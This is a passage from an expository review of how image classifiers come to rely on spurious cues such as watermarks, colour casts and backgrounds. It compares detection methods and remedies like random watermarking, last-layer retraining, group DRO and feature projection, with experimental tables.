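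Clark and colleagues tested a similar cue by changing the lightness of whole pictures. They darkened half of 15,000 animal pictures and lightened half of 15,000 vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97 on test pictures with the same pattern. Their AUROC fell to 0.64 on test pictures where dark and light were equally common in both classes, while networks trained on balanced pictures scored 0.89. The first networks therefore relied heavily on lightness, more than the networks in the watermark experiment relied on the watermark.

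The researchers then measured the share of importance that each attribution method assigned to lightness rather than to hue and saturation. For four of the five methods, this share was higher in bright pictures and lower in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. Only the fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness slightly more importance in altered pictures when the network had learned lightness as a cue. The maps thus wrongly flagged a watermark that the network did not use, and they almost entirely missed a cue that severely damaged accuracy.

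A newer approach looks for spurious cues in the model's internal computation instead of in the picture. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026) breaks down a vision transformer's computation into thousands of simpler features and estimates how strongly each one influences the others. A program then flags a feature as spurious if it strongly influences a class but is rarely active in pictures of that class. In a transformer trained on ImageNet, it flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", both of which Neuhaus and colleagues had already found using human judges. A person still has to look at example pictures to work out what a flagged feature represents.

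To check that the estimated influences were real, Chen and colleagues disabled the ten most influential features for each of 50 classes. CLIP's average accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, while disabling random features did not lower it. This supports the estimates in general, though it doesn't test the graffiti feature by itself.

In principle, this method could find a colour feature, since it does not require a location. But it treats any feature that is both influential and common in a class as a genuine cause. It is therefore better suited to flagging a text tag on a fifth of the horse pictures than a colour cast on nearly all of them, which it would probably accept as genuine.

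Altering the whole picture is a more direct test. Recompressing pictures showed that some detectors of AI-generated images relied on JPEG traces, and balancing the lightness showed that Clark and colleagues' networks relied on lightness. A fall in accuracy after adding a blue cast isn't enough to show that a model relies on the cast, because the cast also hides the yellow of rapeseed. If the model does rely on it, the errors should move towards the class that had the cast in training. An investigator also has to think of the cast before testing for it, whereas someone looking for something else may notice a tag.

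## What reduces the reliance, and what does that show about its cause?

A remedy that changes only one thing can test an explanation. If a network relies on a watermark because the watermark predicts a label, putting the same watermark on pictures of every class should end the reliance, even though the watermark is still as easy to detect. If the network has learned to recognise the object but gives it too little weight, retraining only the final layer should be enough to fix this.

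### Breaking the link with the label

The simplest way to break the link is to delete the marked pictures and retrain. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, note that this also discards everything useful in those pictures, which hurts most when there are few of them. Erasing just the mark isn't always possible, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels under it. They propose instead adding the artefact to pictures of the other classes as well and continuing training.

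The researchers first tried this on handwritten digits. They coloured 20% of the pictures of one digit, trained a network, and repeated the experiment for each digit. All the networks scored about 99% on test sets coloured the same way. When every test digit was in that colour, some networks lost little accuracy, but others fell to about 10% because they classified by colour alone. The researchers then continued training with 20% of every digit's pictures in that colour. Afterwards, all the networks did almost as well on coloured digits as on ordinary ones.

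On ImageNet, a control network got the same extra training without the added artefacts. When all the test pictures carried the Chinese carton text, the network trained with text on other classes was clearly more accurate than the control. The two networks showed no such difference with a small Alibaba watermark found in the corner of some carton pictures, but the watermark hardly lowered the control's accuracy either. It appears in many classes, so it was only a weak signal for "carton".

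Li and colleagues compared a wider range of remedies on ImageNet-W, the validation pictures with Chinese text across the middle. For each remedy, they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns are for test pictures that look like paintings and test pictures whose background comes from a random class instead of the object's own.

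| How they retrained the last layer | Accuracy without text | Text added | Text added, cartons only | Painted style | Random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.4% | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −5.2 |
| Random watermarks | 76.3% | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −5.3 |
| Random painting styles | 75.9% | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −5.7 |
| Random backgrounds | 76.0% | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −4.7 |
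| Extra weight on earlier mistakes | 76.3% | −26.4 | +32 | −69.5 | −5.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3% | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −3.8 |

Training with random watermarks cut the loss from 25.4 points to 5.8 and barely reduced ordinary accuracy. Watermarks were more common in this training than in the original pictures, so the network had ample opportunity to detect them, but their link to cartons changed. This is good evidence that the link causes the reliance and that a watermark's visibility isn't enough by itself.

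Part of the improvement could come from the last layer learning to recognise half-covered objects, since it was trained on watermarked pictures. That can't explain the result for cartons, because getting better at recognising cartons behind the text should have increased the gain on cartons, and the gain fell from 30 points to 14. Some of the remaining gain may come from the original carton watermarks, which were still in the training pictures and still favoured that class.

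Blur, greyscale and chroma blur can similarly reduce reliance on colour aberrations, but they also alter the object, whereas a random watermark changes only the pixels under its strokes.

### When one remedy makes another cue worse

Training on pictures repainted in random styles, a technique called style transfer, is meant to stop a network from relying on texture. It reduced the loss on painted test pictures by about five points, but the gain on cartons from adding text rose from 30 points to 36. Li and colleagues compare such results to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole, in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They suggest that repainting keeps the lettering and can make it stand out more.

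The evidence from cartons is thin. The validation set has only 50 of them, so six points amounts to three pictures, and the loss over all classes grew by only half a point. A dataset of cars shows the effect much more clearly. Li and colleagues pasted city cars and country cars onto backgrounds and put another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, beside each car. In training, the background and the extra object each matched the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinary network lost 11.0 points when only the extra object was misleading and 15.4 when only the background was.

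The researchers then used group DRO, a training method that gives more weight to whichever group of pictures has the highest loss. They grouped the pictures by the type of car and the extra object, ignoring the background. The drop in accuracy from a misleading object shrank to 0.5 points, but the drop from a misleading background doubled to 31.4.

Their own remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains several final layers on top of the same earlier layers. One gets watermarked pictures, one repainted pictures, one pictures with new backgrounds and one unaltered pictures. A separate classifier estimates which kind of alteration $d$ a new picture $x$ has, and the program combines the final layers accordingly:

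$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, g_d(x)$$

Here $g_d(x)$ is the set of class scores from the final layer trained on alteration $d$. If the picture seems to have a watermark, most of the weight goes to the layer trained on watermarks.

The ensemble relied less on every cue in the table than ordinary training did, and its accuracy without added text was only about 0.1 points lower. The weighting mattered, because simply averaging the final layers left a loss of 17.8 points from added text and a gain of 36 on cartons. A single final layer trained on all the alterations together lost only 6.7 points with text, but it did worse than the ensemble on cartons, painted styles and backgrounds. In a vision transformer that had first learned to fill in hidden patches, the ensemble reduced the loss with text from 4.6 points to 2.5 and the gain on cartons from 24 to 6.

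Last Layer Ensemble still depends on the network detecting watermarks, and on a developer knowing beforehand which cues to prepare for. Its success is therefore weaker evidence about the cause of the reliance than the success of random watermarks.

### How a helpful cue can hide a harmful one

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the Whac-A-Mole effect without assuming that any cue becomes stronger. In its simplified model, each cue contributes a fixed weight towards a label, equal to the cue's log-odds in the ordinary noisy case. Randomising a cue in training sets its weight to zero and leaves the other weights unchanged.

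Take an invented classifier of birds whose training data has three cues. The bird itself is right 90% of the time (a vote of 2.20), the background 95% (2.94) and a watermark 80% (1.39). Now suppose a new picture has a misleading background but a helpful watermark. The total for the correct label is

$$2.20 + 1.39 - 2.94 = 0.65$$

and the classifier gets it right. If the developer randomises the watermark in training, the total becomes 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, and the classifier gets the same picture wrong. It doesn't rely on the background any more than before. The watermark had been helping the bird to outvote the background, and that help is gone.

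The developer has still made progress in the worst case, where both cues mislead. The total there rises from −2.13 to −0.74, although the answer is still wrong. Randomising the background instead would have been the better choice, since the bird outvotes the watermark alone by 0.81. In general, the classifier is safe against every combination of misleading cues when

$$s_{\text{object}} > \sum_{j \,\in\, U} s_j$$

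where $s$ is the size of a vote and $U$ is the set of cues that nobody has randomised. A remedy therefore need not deal with every artefact, only with enough of the strong ones. The paper proves that, in this model, each further cue randomised either raises the worst-group accuracy or leaves it the same, even when accuracy falls in other groups.

The result with painted styles could also arise because a network that relies less on texture has less evidence to outweigh the watermark. Li and colleagues' suggestion that the text stands out more fits their numbers equally well, and both explanations could be true.

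### Four artefacts on cats and dogs

*Peel, Don't Whack* tested the voting rule on a deep network, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on small photographs of cats and dogs, 4,000 of each. The photographs had four added artefacts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each artefact agreed with the label 95% of the time. The network correctly classified 99.2% of test pictures when the artefacts followed the same pattern as in training, and 0.0% when all four pointed to the wrong animal.

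Both figures are close to what the votes predict. In pictures this small, the animal alone allows only about 73% accuracy, so its vote is 1.0, while each artefact's vote is 2.9. An ideal classifier that added up these votes would score about 99.6% on ordinary test pictures and misclassify every picture with four misleading artefacts.

When all four artefacts were randomised during training, worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, almost as high as a network can reach using the animal alone. The same type of network could therefore learn the animals from the same photographs, but it failed to use the animals when the artefacts were better predictors.

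The experiment also tested all 16 combinations of randomised and untouched artefacts. When randomising another artefact significantly changed a group's accuracy, the change was in the predicted direction 97.6% of the time. Accuracy dropped by an average of 32.7 points when the newly randomised artefact had been pointing to the right animal while another still misled the network.

Randomising the helpful artefacts was not expected to affect pictures whose misleading artefacts had all been randomised, but accuracy on those pictures fell by 8.5 points. These were mostly pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise and the remaining artefacts had led to the correct answer. Giving up a spurious cue therefore lowers accuracy where the cue still points to the right answer.

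Learning to ignore some artefacts does not seem to help a network ignore others. In a version with eight artefacts, randomising four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Stojnić and colleagues did find that hiding JPEG traces reduced sensitivity to resizing and cameras, perhaps because a network detects all three with shared filters for fine detail, whereas a corner patch and a colour tint have little in common.

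### A stock-photo watermark on birds

The same paper repeated the test on its version of Waterbirds, where the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time and a translucent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark matched it 90%. This network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Randomising the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy rose in both cases, from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds and to 85.8% with random watermarks. As the voting rule predicts, randomising the background, the stronger cue, helped more. Randomising both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

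These edits were exact because the experimenter had built the pictures from separate layers. Edits that damage the object can bring the problem back. When only the background was randomised, replacing the bird with one of the other type in 5% of the edited pictures, without changing the label, lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The swaps made the bird a less reliable cue but did not affect the watermark's reliability.

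Editing ordinary photographs by machine is also harder. When a text-guided image editor made the changes, worst-group accuracy was only 78.9%. The editor rarely damaged the object, but it often failed to alter the cue. Depending on the dataset, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check changed the type of background.

### Had the network learned the object?

A network that ignores the object may never have learned to detect it, or it may detect the object but give it little weight in the final answer. Retraining only the last layer can help tell these cases apart. The earlier layers turn a picture into a list of features, and the last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of them. If retraining those weights restores accuracy, the features must already have contained information about the object.

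Delzer and Bender describe a common version of this method called deep feature reweighting. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last one on a small set with equal numbers of pictures from every combination of label and cue. The table compares it with other remedies for the bird network in *Peel, Don't Whack*. One of them, Just Train Twice, gives extra weight to the pictures that an early version of the network got wrong.

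| Remedy | Layers retrained | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.5% |
| Just Train Twice | All | 83.1% |
| Group DRO | All | 85.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | Last | 89.6% |
| Background and watermark randomised | Last | 95.7% |
| Background and watermark randomised | All | 98.2% |

Replacing the weights in the last layer recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the bird network already had good features for birds but weighted them poorly. The ImageNet-W results suggest the same cause, since Li and colleagues reduced the damage from the watermark by changing only the last layer. Their ResNet-50 could already recognise most objects in unmarked images, so its earlier layers unsurprisingly contained useful features for recognising those objects.

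In the network trained from scratch on cats and dogs, however, retraining the last layer with all four artefacts randomised raised the worst-group accuracy only to 19.0%, compared with 70.9% when all the layers could change. The paper concludes that the earlier layers never represented the animal. The gap shows that those layers lacked something the last layer needed. But always answering "dog" would score 50% in each of these groups, so a score of 19.0% means the artefacts were still misleading the retrained layer. The animal may have been absent from the features, or too entangled with the artefacts for the last layer's weighted sum to separate them.

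The two networks fit different explanations of shortcut learning. In the bird network, the problem was mostly how much weight each cue got, as the log-odds and max-margin accounts describe. In the cat and dog network, an easy cue seems to have kept the network from learning a harder one. The obvious reason for the difference is that the bird network was first trained on ImageNet, which gave it features for many kinds of animal before its training included any watermark. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the cat and dog pictures were also smaller, with more artefacts and a less recognisable object.

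Correcting the reliance takes less work if the network has already learned features for the object, because a developer can retrain the last layer in minutes. If those features are missing, the rest of the network has to learn them.

### Removing the artefact from the features

Another approach leaves the training data alone and removes the artefact's signal inside the network. Anders and colleagues collect the features of pictures with and without the artefact, all from the same class so that the object doesn't differ systematically. They then train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction $v$ that stands for the artefact. An extra step in the network replaces each picture's features $a$ by

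$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z)$$

where $z$ is the average for pictures without the artefact. Suppose there are just two features, and the second one measures the watermark. A picture with features (4, 3) and an average of (2, 0.5) for clean pictures becomes (4, 0.5). The object's feature stays the same, and the watermark's takes the value typical of a clean picture. This is called a projection, because it flattens the features along one direction.

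The projected networks were more accurate than the originals on coloured digits when all the test digits had the artefact's colour. As a control, the researchers projected along a random direction, which made the networks much worse. The benefit therefore came from removing the colour rather than from projection itself.

They also tried the projection on a skin-lesion classifier, using the coloured discs, which they describe as plasters, that appear beside many benign moles. Adding the disc's direction to the features at a middle layer lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.30, and the projection restored it to 0.96. The drop shows that this direction can strongly affect the classifier's answer. The recovery is weaker evidence, because the projection removed the same direction that they had just added.

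Projection works well only if the direction it removes represents the artefact and little else. Some ImageNet pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, have rounded corners, and those pictures all show the same person in the same blue stole. A classifier that separates them from the other stole pictures can use the blue cloth as well as the corners, so removing its direction may also remove information about the stole. The best layer depends on the artefact, since simple ones such as a border were easier to isolate in early layers, and more complex ones such as a mannequin's head in later layers.

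Anders and colleagues warn that a projection without further training does not make a network generalise better, because the network gets no chance to learn other features. It is mainly useful for estimating how well the network performs without the artefact. A projection can show that a signal influences the network's answers, but not why training made the network use it.

### Correction with eight counterexamples

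A developer may have very few pictures that contradict the cue. Delzer and Bender set up a deliberately difficult version of this problem, with 800 training pictures and 200 more for choosing the best settings. One task was to recognise smiling faces. Every face had a watermark in the corner, which was bold on 98% of the smiling faces and faint on 98% of the others. Another task was to find breast cancer in tissue pictures from two hospitals in Camelyon17, a public dataset. One hospital's pictures were pinker and the other's more purple, and Delzer and Bender again tied the colour to the label at 98%. Each rare combination of cue and label had eight training pictures.

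They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each task and then tried to reduce its reliance on the cue. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of label and cue, with accuracy on the worst combination in brackets.

| Correction | Smiling faces, watermark | Tissue, colour cast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% (7.3%) | 55.3% (9.2%) |
| Deep feature reweighting | 57.5% (34.1%) | 63.2% (23.0%) |
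| Group DRO | 56.3% (4.8%) | 72.6% (53.9%) |
| Projection, then further training | 65.9% (27.6%) | 72.1% (62.6%) |
| Penalty for responding to the artefact's direction | 68.7% (32.6%) | 81.3% (68.7%) |
| New pictures with the cue changed | 79.6% (51.2%) | 78.7% (45.9%) |

The last method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, creates the missing counterexamples. An image generator alters each picture until the classifier's prediction changes. Another network, trained on balanced data and standing in for a human expert, then checks whether the object really changed. If a face is still not smiling but its watermark has become bolder, the picture goes into the training set with the label "not smiling". This method had the highest average accuracy in six of the study's nine tests. The network trained on balanced data gave it an advantage, but most of the other methods had different help, the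 correct cue label for every training picture.

No method was best in every case. In another version of the tissue data, where only one combination was rare, new pictures and the penalty did not improve on the original 75.4%, while deep feature reweighting reached 81.8%.

The weak results for deep feature reweighting in the table don't prove that the networks had failed to learn the object. The smallest group had eight pictures, which limited the balanced set to 32, all from the original training data. The tissue network already classified every training picture correctly, as one would expect if it had memorised the counterexamples, so there was hardly any loss left to reduce. On a dataset of ovarian follicles, where size was the spurious cue, the balanced set had 372 pictures, and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly before reweighting. The method raised the average there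 from 72.5% to 82.7%.

Even choosing between corrected networks was unreliable, because the validation set had only two pictures of each rare combination. One lucky answer could change the measured accuracy for a combination by 50 percentage points.

Most of these methods also require knowing which training pictures contain the artefact. Delzer and Bender tried to identify them with SpRAy, which groups pictures by their attribution maps. On the faces, it identified 30 pictures as non-smiling with a bold watermark, but only six were. The penalty method's average accuracy on the faces fell from 68.7% to 57.0% when it used SpRAy's labels instead of the correct ones.

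A few of the tissue pictures, all from one hospital, had a black bar across part of the image, and by chance all of them showed healthy tissue. SpRAy separated these pictures from the rest but missed the colour cast, which was far more common but stood out less. In the version with only one rare combination, it did find a group that mostly matched the cast: nine of the 11 pictures that it assigned to the rare combination belonged there. SpRAy can therefore sometimes detect a colour cast, particularly since Delzer and Bender could use maps from deeper layers, where a cue does not need a location in the picture. But a correction based on the groups with the black bar would have targeted the bar, and the network could have kept diagnosing cancer by the colour of the slide.
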